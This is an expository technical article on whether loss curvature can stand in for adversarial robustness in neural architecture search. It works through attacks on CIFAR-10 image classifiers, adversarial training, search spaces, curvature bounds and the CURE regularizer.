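# Loss curvature as a stand-in for adversarial robustness in neural architecture search

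## What is being searched for, and why is robustness expensive to test?

Neural architecture search automates the design of neural networks. A program chooses which operations a network performs and how they connect, which engineers used to do by hand. Most searches look for designs that classify accurately, but a smaller line of work looks for designs that also stay accurate when someone deliberately alters the input to cause a mistake. Testing for this robustness takes far more computation than testing for plain accuracy, so researchers have looked for measurements that predict it with less computation. One candidate is loss curvature. The loss is a score for how wrong a network's answer is, which training reduces, and its curvature is how sharply that score bends as the input changes. The evidence on whether curvature predicts robustness comes almost entirely from image classifiers, mostly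 small ones trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. The perturbation limit, written ε, is usually the largest change the attacker may make to any one pixel value. On CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, which means the attacker may raise or lower each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a particular attack and limit, and it is hard to interpret unless both are stated.

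Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack in wide use, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list with one entry per pixel value, each entry giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that training already uses to adjust weights, produces the whole list in one pass forward and one pass back. The attacker then moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

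$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The attack works because small changes add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If the loss were a linear function of them, with an average slope of m, changing one value by 8/255 would change the loss by about 0.03m, while changing all of them by that amount in the right directions would raise it by about 96m. Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to argue that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

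FGSM relies on the gradient at the starting image for the whole length of the step. Where the loss bends, that gradient is soon out of date. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is α, and Π moves any pixel value more than ε from the original back to that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran this attack from a random starting point within the limit. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The same network was less accurate under stronger attacks, so robust accuracy measured with any one attack is an upper bound on the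 true value.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed how loose that bound can be by re-testing defences from recent conferences. Its test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the network as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically and maximise different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, which helps when a network's gradients are misleading. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 published models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, and it has become the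 standard final test.

### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on the attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed clean and FGSM-altered images half and half, and on handwritten digits this cut a network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues wrote the general problem as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

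In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change δ, with no entry larger than ε, that raises the loss most. The trainer then chooses weights that minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the data, which is the outer minimization. In practice the trainer attacks each batch of images and then updates the weights on the attacked copies.

FGSM would take little compute as the inner attack, but Mądry and colleagues found that at large ε the network overfits to the narrow set of examples FGSM generates and shows no resistance to PGD. They used seven PGD steps instead, and many later papers have kept that setting. Those seven steps account for most of the compute described below.

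### Two search spaces

*HERCULES*, a survey of the field by Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2026), divides architecture search into a search space (the available designs), a search strategy (how to move among them) and a way of estimating how well each design performs. Curvature is one possible way to make that estimate. Studies of curvature often use one of two search spaces, both of which build a network by stacking copies of a small unit called a cell, so the search only has to design the cell.

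Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, used a search space small enough that every design in it could be trained. The cell has 4 nodes, each holding an intermediate version of the image, and 6 edges, one from every earlier node to every later one. Each edge carries one of 5 operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, 3×3 average pooling, a skip connection that copies its input unchanged, or "zeroize", which deletes the edge. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 designs, but only 6,466 are distinct because skips and deleted edges make many of them equivalent. Dong and Yang trained every design on three image datasets, for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), and published the results, so anyone testing a search method can look up a design's accuracy.

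Nobody could do that for the other space. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, used a cell with two inputs, four intermediate nodes and one output. It has 14 edges to fill from eight operations, and the network uses two different kinds of cell. They put the total at about 10¹⁸ architectures. Their way through is a supernet: one large network that contains all the candidates and shares weights among them. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) gives the other common names, "weight-sharing" and "one-shot" model. Each edge of the DARTS supernet computes every operation at once and outputs a weighted average:

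$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}\; o(x)$$

The numbers α (unrelated to the PGD step size) are the architecture parameters. The fraction is a softmax, which turns them into positive shares that sum to one. With three operations and parameters 1, 0 and 0, the shares are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The shares vary smoothly with the parameters, so gradient descent can adjust them. DARTS alternates between updating the architecture parameters to lower the loss on validation images and updating the ordinary weights to lower the loss on training images.

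The search ends with discretisation, which keeps the two strongest incoming operations at each intermediate node, taken from different earlier nodes, and discards the rest. The researcher then trains the resulting network from scratch. In the three-operation example, the discarded operations held 42% of the edge's weighting. The supernet and the final network are therefore different functions, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and a property measured on one may not carry over to the other. However, the search is much faster, taking 4 GPU-days (one GPU running for four days), compared with 2,000 and 3,150 for earlier methods of similar accuracy.

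### Does the design matter?

Searching for robust architectures is worthwhile only if robustness depends on more than a network's size and training. To check whether it does, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked all 6,466 distinct NAS-Bench-201 designs in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*. The 408 cells with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions all have the same parameter count, but their mean adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from about 21% to 40%. Most of the best of these cells placed the two convolutions one after the other, while a lone convolution directly connecting the cell's input to its output seemed to reduce robustness.

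A factor of two at equal size is a large effect, but two details of the set-up qualify it. The figure averages over four attacks and a range of limits, many of them well below 8/255, so it is not a robust accuracy in the usual sense. Jung and colleagues also attacked only networks that had undergone normal training. In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained the same 6,466 designs and still found a wide spread, from roughly 40% to 70% under FGSM on CIFAR-10, though they did not hold size fixed. Design therefore matters under both kinds of training, but the designs rank differently. Under PGD at 8/255, the two sets of results have a rank correlation of only 0.38, where 1 would mean an identical order.

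### The cost of a thousand candidates

We can measure compute in gradient computations, each of which is one forward and one backward pass through the network for a single image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Normal training for 200 epochs uses one gradient per image per epoch, or 10 million in total. Adversarial training with seven-step PGD uses seven gradients to build each attack and an eighth to update the weights, so the same 200 epochs take 80 million.

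Attacking the finished network with twenty-step PGD takes 20 gradients per test image. AutoAttack takes up to 1,900 gradients. One of its PGD variants takes up to 100, while the other variant and FAB take up to 900 each because they try nine wrong classes in turn. Square Attack, also part of AutoAttack, adds up to 5,000 forward passes.

| Step | Per candidate | For 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
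| Normal training, 200 epochs | 10 million gradients | 10 billion |
| Adversarial training, 7-step PGD, 200 epochs | 80 million gradients | 80 billion |
| 20-step PGD attack on the test set | 0.2 million gradients | 0.2 billion |
| AutoAttack on the test set, at most | 19 million gradients and 50 million forward passes | 19 billion and 50 billion |

The AutoAttack row is an upper bound on compute, since an evaluator can drop an image as soon as one attack has fooled the network on it. Weak networks therefore take less compute to test than robust ones.

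Published compute times support this arithmetic. Wu and colleagues cut training to 50 epochs and still needed 34 hours on 350 GPUs to train and evaluate all 6,466 designs once on one dataset, a little under two GPU-hours per design. Three datasets and three random seeds brought the total to about 107,000 GPU-hours. NAS-Bench-201 networks are also tiny. Liu and colleagues needed 1.5 GPU-days to train their larger, final CIFAR-10 network normally. Adversarial training would multiply that by eight, and training 1,000 candidates this way would take 12,000 GPU-days on 2018 hardware. Newer chips reduce the total, but adversarial training still takes eight times as long as normal training.

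Supernets can reduce the computation needed to test robustness. In *When NAS Meets Robustness*, Guo, Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a supernet once, then drew 1,000 candidates from it by switching off the operations each candidate lacks. They fine-tuned each candidate for three epochs before attacking it, because candidates that used the supernet's weights unchanged scored much lower.

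A proxy, a quick measurement used in place of the quantity of interest, could save more compute, depending on when it can be taken. The table shows that a PGD attack takes only 0.25% as much compute as the adversarial training before it, so a curvature measurement that replaced the attack but still required a fully trained network would save almost nothing. To be useful, the measurement must work on a supernet during the search, on a partly trained network, or on an untrained one. A proxy computed on an untrained network, using a few batches of data or none, is called a zero-cost proxy.

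### Curvature in two variables

Suppose an image had only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the loss were L = 2x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂². The gradient is (4x₁ + 2x₂, 2x₁ + 4x₂). At the point (1, 0) it equals (4, 2), so the loss climbs twice as fast along the first pixel as along the second. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which records how the gradient itself changes:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

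Each 4 is the curvature along one pixel. The 2s mean that raising one pixel steepens the slope along the other. An eigenvector of H is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. The eigenvalue is also the curvature of the loss in that direction. Multiplying H by (1, 1) gives (6, 6), so the eigenvalue is 6, and multiplying H by (1, −1) gives (2, −2), so the eigenvalue is 2. Starting from the origin, a step of length t raises the loss by 3t² in the first direction and by t² in the second. Checking each pixel separately would give a curvature of 4 both times and miss the largest curvature, 6, which appears only when both pixels move together.

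The eigenspectrum is the full set of eigenvalues, here 6 and 2, and λmax is the largest of them. For a CIFAR-10 image, the Hessian has about 9.4 million entries and 3,072 eigenvalues, some of which may be negative where the loss bends downwards.

Three Hessians appear in this literature. The input Hessian contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values, with the weights held fixed. The weight Hessian contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's weights. The architecture Hessian contains the second derivatives of a supernet's validation loss with respect to the architecture parameters α. The three need not agree. "Hessian" on its own will mean the input Hessian, since the attacker changes the input.

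### Kendall's tau

A search needs its proxy to rank designs in the right order, but the proxy's values hardly matter. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. Suppose four designs rank A, B, C, D from most to least robust, and a proxy ranks them A, C, D, B. The proxy orders four of the six pairs correctly (A–B, A–C, A–D and C–D) and two incorrectly (B–C and B–D). Tau is the number of correct pairs minus the number of incorrect pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, or (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0. Since low curvature is supposed to go with high robustness, a useful curvature proxy has a strongly negative tau unless the researcher first flips the sign of the curvature values.

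Tau counts every pair equally, which does not quite match the purpose of a search. A proxy that swaps only C and D scores 0.67, and so does one that swaps only A and B, but only the swap of A and B makes a search that keeps the top-ranked design pick the wrong one.

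## Why should a curved loss make a network easier to fool?

Curvature can rank designs by robustness only if it is related to how far an attacker must move an image before the network misclassifies it. The usual argument for this relationship uses a quadratic approximation of the loss near an image, which gives a formula for that distance. The argument is sound, but it ranks two networks correctly only if they match in several other respects.

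### The loss near one image

Let x be an image that the network classifies correctly and r a small change to it. The second-order Taylor expansion of the loss around x is

$$\ell(x+r) \approx \ell(x) + g^\top r + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r$$

where g is the gradient at x and H the Hessian. The term gᵀr multiplies the slope at each pixel value by the change to that value and adds up the results. If the loss were linear, that would be the whole rise. The last term corrects for bending: a step of length d along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ adds ½λd².

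*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) applies this approximation to a two-class classifier. The standard log loss is ℓ = −log p, where p is the network's probability for the correct class. The answer flips once p falls to one half, where the loss is log 2, about 0.693. The margin c = log 2 − ℓ(x) is how much the attacker must still raise the loss. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.82, the loss is about 0.2 and the margin about 0.5. No margin can exceed 0.693, because the loss cannot go below zero.

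The smallest perturbation that reaches the threshold is

$$r^* = \arg\min_r \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad g^\top r + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r \ge c$$

where ‖r‖ is the Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. The longer r* is, the harder the network is to fool on that image. With more than two classes, a network can still be right when p is below one half, so reaching log 2 is necessary for a mistake but may not be enough.

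### Two bounds on the distance

Finding r* exactly requires the whole Hessian. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead trapped its length between two expressions that need only the largest eigenvalue. Suppose λmax is at least zero and u is its eigenvector, scaled to length 1. Then

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\lambda_{\max}}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\lambda_{\max}c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right) \;\le\; \|r^*\| \;\le\; \frac{|g^\top u|}{\lambda_{\max}}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\lambda_{\max}c}{(g^\top u)^2}}-1\right)$$

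The lower bound comes from giving the attacker the best of everything. A perturbation of length d gains most from the slope by pointing along the gradient, which yields ‖g‖d. It gains most from bending by pointing along u, which yields ½λmax d². One perturbation may not manage both, so the sum of the two is a ceiling on the rise. Since r* does reach the threshold, its length must satisfy

$$\|g\|\,d + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max} d^2 \ge c$$

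The left side grows with d, so the positive root of the corresponding quadratic equation is the lower bound on d.

To prove the upper bound, we need only one attack that works. The attacker can move along u, or along −u if the loss slopes downwards along u. After a distance d, the loss has risen by |gᵀu|d + ½λmax d². Setting this equal to c and solving for d gives the right-hand expression. Since r* is the shortest perturbation that succeeds, it cannot be longer than this one.

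The two expressions differ only in that one contains ‖g‖ and the other |gᵀu|. Their ratio, a = |gᵀu|/‖g‖, is the alignment between the gradient and the most curved direction. It runs from 0, when they are at right angles, to 1, when they are parallel. At a = 1 the bounds coincide and the distance is exact. Rearranged so that it also works at zero curvature, it reads

$$\|r^*\| = \frac{2c}{\|g\| + \sqrt{\|g\|^2 + 2\lambda_{\max}c}}$$

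More curvature makes the denominator larger and the distance shorter, and so does a steeper gradient.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give a simplified lower bound, c/‖g‖ − 2λmax c²/‖g‖³, and a simplified upper bound, c/|gᵀu|, but these lose most of the information in the full versions. The upper bound no longer includes curvature. With a margin of 0.5 and a gradient norm of 1, the simplified lower bound has already fallen to zero at a curvature of 1, where the full lower bound is 0.414.

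We can safely assume that λmax is not negative for most image classifiers. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) proves this for ReLU networks, whose hidden units pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. With the usual loss, all the Hessian eigenvalues of such a network are zero or positive at almost every input. The number of non-zero eigenvalues is also at most the number of classes, so on CIFAR-10 at most ten of the 3,072 are non-zero.

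### Where the ranking holds and where it breaks

With a margin of 0.5, a gradient norm of 1 and full alignment, the attacker must move the image by 0.5 at zero curvature, 0.414 at a curvature of 1, and 0.309 at a curvature of 4, which is 38% less than for the flat loss. The effect of curvature depends on the size of 2λmax c relative to ‖g‖². If 2λmax c is much smaller, the distance stays close to the flat-loss value, c/‖g‖. If it is much larger, the distance approaches √(2c/λmax), so quadrupling the curvature roughly halves the distance.

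These comparisons vary only curvature. Two real networks will also differ in their gradients and margins, so the more curved one can be harder to fool. In each row below, both networks have a margin of 0.5, a gradient norm of 1 and full alignment unless the row gives another value.

| What differs besides curvature | More curved network | Distance | Less curved network | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
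| Gradient norm | curvature 4, gradient 0.5 | 0.390 | curvature 2, gradient 1 | 0.366 |
| Margin | curvature 4, margin 0.6 | 0.352 | curvature 1, margin 0.3 | 0.265 |
| Alignment | curvature 4, alignment 0 | 0.433 | curvature 1, alignment 1 | 0.414 |

In the first row, twice the curvature does less harm than twice the slope. In the alignment row, the more curved network is assumed to bend in only one direction, at right angles to its gradient. An attacker therefore has to split the step, moving 0.25 along the gradient and 0.354 along the curved direction, and each part raises the loss by 0.25. In the other network, slope and curvature both raise the loss in the same direction, so the attacker doesn't have to split the step.

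So λmax reliably orders networks by robustness only when their margins, gradients and alignments are similar. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues make the same point about margins and gradients, noting that small curvature helps when the other parameters stay fixed and that a large gradient hurts. They add that forcing gradients to be small can give a false sense of robustness, because it hampers gradient-based attacks without necessarily moving the decision boundary.

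### Slope and curvature usually rise together

How often would such misrankings happen? In a ReLU network the gradient and the Hessian are not free to vary independently. Near almost any image, the scores that the network computes for each class before the softmax are linear functions of the pixel values. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, used this to write the Hessian exactly:

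$$H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W^\top$$

Here p is the list of class probabilities and W holds the gradient of each class's score. With two classes, everything reduces to a single vector w, the gradient of the difference between the correct class's score and the other's. Writing p now for the probability of the correct class, the loss gradient is −(1−p)w and the Hessian is p(1−p)wwᵀ. Both lie along w, so the alignment is exactly 1, and

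$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\|g\|^2$$

At a margin of 0.5 this makes the curvature 4.7 times the squared gradient norm for every such network. Ranking by curvature is then always correct among networks with equal margins, but it is redundant because the gradient norm gives the same ranking with less computation.

The two-class case also allows a check on the quadratic approximation. If the scores stay linear up to the decision boundary, the margin is 0.5 and the gradient norm is 1, then the true distance to the boundary is 0.27. Ignoring curvature gives 0.5, while the quadratic formula gives 0.295, which removes most of the error.

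Singla and colleagues proved a similar result for many classes. As the number of classes grows and the network's confidence approaches certainty, one eigenvalue dominates the Hessian and its eigenvector becomes parallel to the gradient. They were studying maps of which pixels matter to a prediction. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, adding the Hessian changed those maps little when the network was confident but could change them a lot when it was not.

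Curvature could be informative in its own right because it can capture bending that the exact formula leaves out. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and its slope changes abruptly where two pieces meet. The Hessian at a single point misses those changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore measured how the gradient changes over a small but finite step, arguing that an attacker cares about the neighbourhood of an image, not just an infinitely small part of it.

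The neighbourhood raises a difficulty of its own, since curvature at x need not persist further out. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, proved a lower bound that does without the quadratic approximation. In its Euclidean form, any perturbation δ that flips a two-class classifier satisfies

$$\|\delta\| \ge \max_{R>0}\, \min\left\{R,\; \frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\| + \tfrac{R}{2}K_R}\right\}$$

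where f is the correct class's score minus the other's, and K_R is the largest curvature of f, upward or downward, anywhere within a distance R of the image. With f(x) = 0.5, a gradient norm of 1 and a curvature of 4 throughout, the bound is 0.309, the same number as before. If the curvature were 4 at the image but 16 a short way off, the guaranteed distance would fall to 0.195. Measuring at x alone would miss that drop. Searching the whole neighbourhood for the largest curvature takes too much computation, so when Mustafa and colleagues turned the bound into a training method they measured curvature at the image only, which brings the quadratic assumption back. The proof also requires scores with continuous second derivatives, and ReLU networks do not have them.

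### How well the gradient and the curved direction line up

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the alignment on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It averaged 0.43 for a normally trained network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, in which they trained the same network for a few more epochs on adversarial examples. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions would have an alignment of about 0.02, so both averages are far above chance. But they correspond to quite different angles, about 65 degrees for 0.43 and about 26 degrees for 0.90.

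Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that their bounds are approximately tight in practice, which is fair for the fine-tuned network. With a margin of 0.5, a gradient norm of 1 and a curvature of 4, an alignment of 0.90 confines the distance to between 0.309 and 0.323. With the normally trained network's alignment of 0.43, the range is 0.309 to 0.404. A fully aligned network with half the curvature has a distance of 0.366, which falls inside that wider range, so for normally trained networks even a twofold difference in curvature may not be enough to tell which is safer.

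The bounds also use Euclidean length, while attacks on CIFAR-10 usually limit the change to each pixel value. Changing one value by ε gives a perturbation of length ε, but changing all 3,072 values by ε gives one of length about 55ε. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the bounds can be converted to per-pixel limits, but the converted bounds can be loose by a factor of up to about 55. This is far larger than any of the differences in distance above, so the converted bounds cannot be used to rank two networks.

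### The result that searches rely on

Papers on architecture search mostly cite a different result, from *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had studied the smallest perturbation that raises the loss to a fixed threshold. Zhao, Chen and colleagues instead studied how high the loss can rise when the size of the perturbation is limited.

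Zhao and colleagues studied mode connectivity, the finding that a curve of equally good networks often joins two separately trained networks of the same design. To find such a curve, a researcher takes the two sets of weights as endpoints and trains a third set, which bends the path between them to keep the loss low along it. Each point t on the path, from 0 to 1, is a complete network with its own weights. Zhao and colleagues assume that every network on the path has the same clean loss and that the quadratic approximation holds around each image. Under these assumptions, they conclude that, as the alignment approaches 1, the worst-case loss within the limit correlates with λmax along the path.

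What "correlates" amounts to is easiest to see at full alignment. Moving a distance ε along the gradient, in whichever sense raises the loss, then collects the largest possible gain from the slope and from the bending at once:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta) = L + \varepsilon\|g\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\lambda_{\max}$$

Two networks with the same clean loss L and the same gradient norm ‖g‖ differ in worst-case loss by exactly ½ε² times the difference in their λmax, so worst-case loss rises linearly with λmax. When the gradient norms differ, this relation can fail. In the first row of the table, one network has curvature 4 and gradient norm 0.5, and the other has curvature 2 and gradient norm 1. At ε = 0.3 their losses rise by 0.33 and 0.39, so the more curved network is safer. At ε = 0.6 the rises are 1.02 and 0.96, so the more curved network is less safe. The order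 switches at ε = 0.5 because the slope term grows with ε and the curvature term grows with ε².

The theorem therefore depends on equal gradient norms, which the proof does not properly establish. Zhao and colleagues derive them by differentiating the constant-loss assumption with respect to the image. That step is valid only if two networks on the path have the same loss at every image in a neighbourhood of x. But then their Hessians are also the same, so λmax does not vary between them and cannot correlate with anything. If the losses agree only at x itself, the gradients can still differ. The conclusion does follow if equal gradient norms are assumed separately, but that is a strong assumption for networks with different weights, and even stronger for different architectures.

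The alignment condition is also demanding. If the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, an alignment of a guarantees that the curvature along the gradient is at least a²λmax. This bound is 81% of λmax at an alignment of 0.90, but only 18% at 0.43. Zhao and colleagues cite measurements by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues as evidence that the alignment is usually large, in both normally and adversarially trained networks, but 0.43 is weak support for a limit in which the alignment approaches 1.

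Zhao and colleagues' experiment is more persuasive than their proof. On CIFAR-10, they joined pairs of VGG networks, an older design with 13 convolutional layers, by paths and took nine networks at equal intervals along each path. They attacked each network with ten-step PGD at 8/255 on the whole test set and computed its λmax. The table gives the Pearson correlation they report between λmax and the loss under attack, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relation. They also ran two of the pairings on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

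| Networks at the two ends | CIFAR-10, normally trained path | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained path | CIFAR-100, normally trained path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normally trained | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| One of each | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Both adversarially trained | 0.86 | 0.94 | – |

The correlation between λmax and the attacked loss is weakest where both endpoints and the path itself had only normal training. The alignment figures give reason to expect this, although other differences between the paths could also cause it. At a correlation of 0.71, a linear fit on λmax explains about half of the variation in the attacked loss. The clean loss was roughly constant along most of the paths. Between a normal and an adversarially trained network, it rose gradually towards the adversarially trained end, yet the correlation there was still high.

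The nine networks are neighbours on one curve and share a design, so they are not nine independent tests. The correlation also cannot show that curvature is responsible, since a steeper slope raises the attacked loss by itself and tends to bring higher curvature with it. Zhao and colleagues add that λmax followed the loss on adversarial examples, but not necessarily the error rate on them. This matters a great deal for architecture search, which tries to improve robust accuracy, because an attack can push the loss on an already misclassified image much higher without changing that accuracy.

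*AdvRush* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2021) applies the result to architecture search. It restates the result as a theorem about the weights of a single architecture, applies it to the normally trained end of the path, and then sets out to find the architecture with the smallest λmax after normal training. That last step does not follow from the theorem, because a correlation along a path only compares networks of one design. Two different designs have no path between them on which the clean loss stays constant. Their gradients can differ by any amount, and normal training is the case with the weakest measured alignment. Low curvature may still pick out robust architectures, but the evidence has to come from experiments that compare architectures. This is even more true for searches that measure curvature on untrained networks, which have no low clean loss to hold constant.

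### Are networks too linear or too curved?

This seems to contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. They were arguing against an earlier guess that extreme nonlinearity was to blame, and they expected that resisting attacks would require more nonlinear models, which would be harder to train. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues take the opposite position, that a loss closer to linear around the data makes a network more robust.

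The formula for the worst-case loss resolves much of the conflict because it has both a slope term and a curvature term. Goodfellow and colleagues were describing the slope term, which by itself lets the attacker reach the threshold after a distance of c/‖g‖. Their clearest example is logistic regression, which was easy to fool even though its score is exactly linear in the pixels. A model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1. The curvature term adds to the slope term, so for a given slope, a network is easier to fool if its loss bends upwards.

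The two groups also mean different things by "linear". Goodfellow and colleagues applied the word to the scores that a network computes, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues to the loss, so the same model can have scores that are too linear and a loss that is too curved. Logistic regression, for example, has a linear score and a loss with curvature p(1−p)‖w‖². At a probability of 0.82 and a loss gradient of norm 1, the curvature is 4.7, all of it due to a steep linear score passing through the log loss.

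There is still a factual disagreement over whether ordinary deep networks are close to linear across the range that an attacker can use. If the loss were linear across that range, FGSM would find the worst case in a single step and PGD could not improve on it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked a normally trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer classifier, on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 4/255. Its robust accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under twenty-step PGD. After adversarial fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The normal network's loss evidently bends a great deal within 4/255, so the linear account leaves out a large part of that network's weakness, though it fits the fine-tuned network much better.

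Fast adversarial training uses one-step attacks to save computation. Work on it links the same curvature to the kind of failure that Mądry and colleagues saw when they trained on FGSM. *SORA* (2026) describes it as well established that this failure accompanies a change in the shape of the loss, which several earlier studies found becomes highly distorted as the failure sets in. A one-step attack relies on the loss being nearly linear, so training against it stops working when the loss curves too much.

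Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can represent a function that is constant around each training image and still gives different images different labels. This is the kind of nonlinearity they hoped for. Such a function has no slope or curvature inside the perturbation limit, so the bounds of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues would favour it too. It would have to bend only further out, in the gaps between images of different classes.

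## Does lowering curvature actually raise robustness?

Lower curvature should make a network more robust if its margins and gradients stay the same, but training changes all three together. Finding that robust networks have low curvature would show only a correlation, because smaller gradients could cause both. A better test is to lower the curvature on purpose and then attack the network.

### Adversarial training flattens the loss

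Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first established the correlation between curvature and robustness. They adversarially fine-tuned a ResNet-18 for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 images altered with DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small change to an image that flips the network's label. Starting from a trained network let them separate the effect of the adversarial images from other differences that arise when a network is trained adversarially from scratch.

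They then estimated all 3,072 Hessian eigenvalues at 100 random test images, before and after fine-tuning. The original network had a few large eigenvalues and many small ones, and fine-tuning made the large ones much smaller. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy at 4/255 from 0.2% to 56.9% under twenty-step PGD, and from 11.0% to 57.5% under DeepFool. Curvature also fell on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

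But adversarial training also changes other things about a network, so the flattening could be a by-product. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues raised this objection themselves and designed a second experiment to answer it.

### Penalising curvature directly

The second experiment used CURE (curvature regularization), which adds a curvature penalty to the training loss and never trains on adversarial images. The ideal penalty would be the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is large if the loss bends sharply in any direction, upwards or downwards. For the two-pixel Hessian with eigenvalues 6 and 2, it would be 36 + 4 = 40. This sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random directions z with independent standard normal entries, so computing the eigenvalues is unnecessary.

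Averaging over many directions still takes a lot of computation. Since only a few directions are sharply curved, and the gradient tends to point towards them, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single direction, the one FGSM would take. They approximated Hz by the change in the gradient over a short step h, which gives the training loss

$$\ell(x) + \gamma\,\big\|\nabla \ell(x+hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\big\|^2, \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla \ell(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla \ell(x))\|}$$

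where γ sets the strength of the penalty. They fine-tuned two normally trained networks this way for 20 epochs. The penalty needs two backward passes, compared with around ten for a strong attack. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with twenty-step PGD at 8/255 as the attack.

| Network and images | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
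| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE reached 83% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training on the smaller network and 90% on the larger one. On SVHN, under a ten-step PGD attack at 12/255, it raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training.

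A penalty on gradients might have made them useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. To check, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked the WideResNet with SPSA, which estimates slopes from loss values at random nearby points and needs no backpropagation. The network's accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA and 41.1% under PGD with 40 or 100 steps. If the gradients had been misleading, SPSA should have reduced accuracy more than PGD did, but it reduced it less. On a batch of 1,000 images, the two attacks also reached similar results on all but a few.

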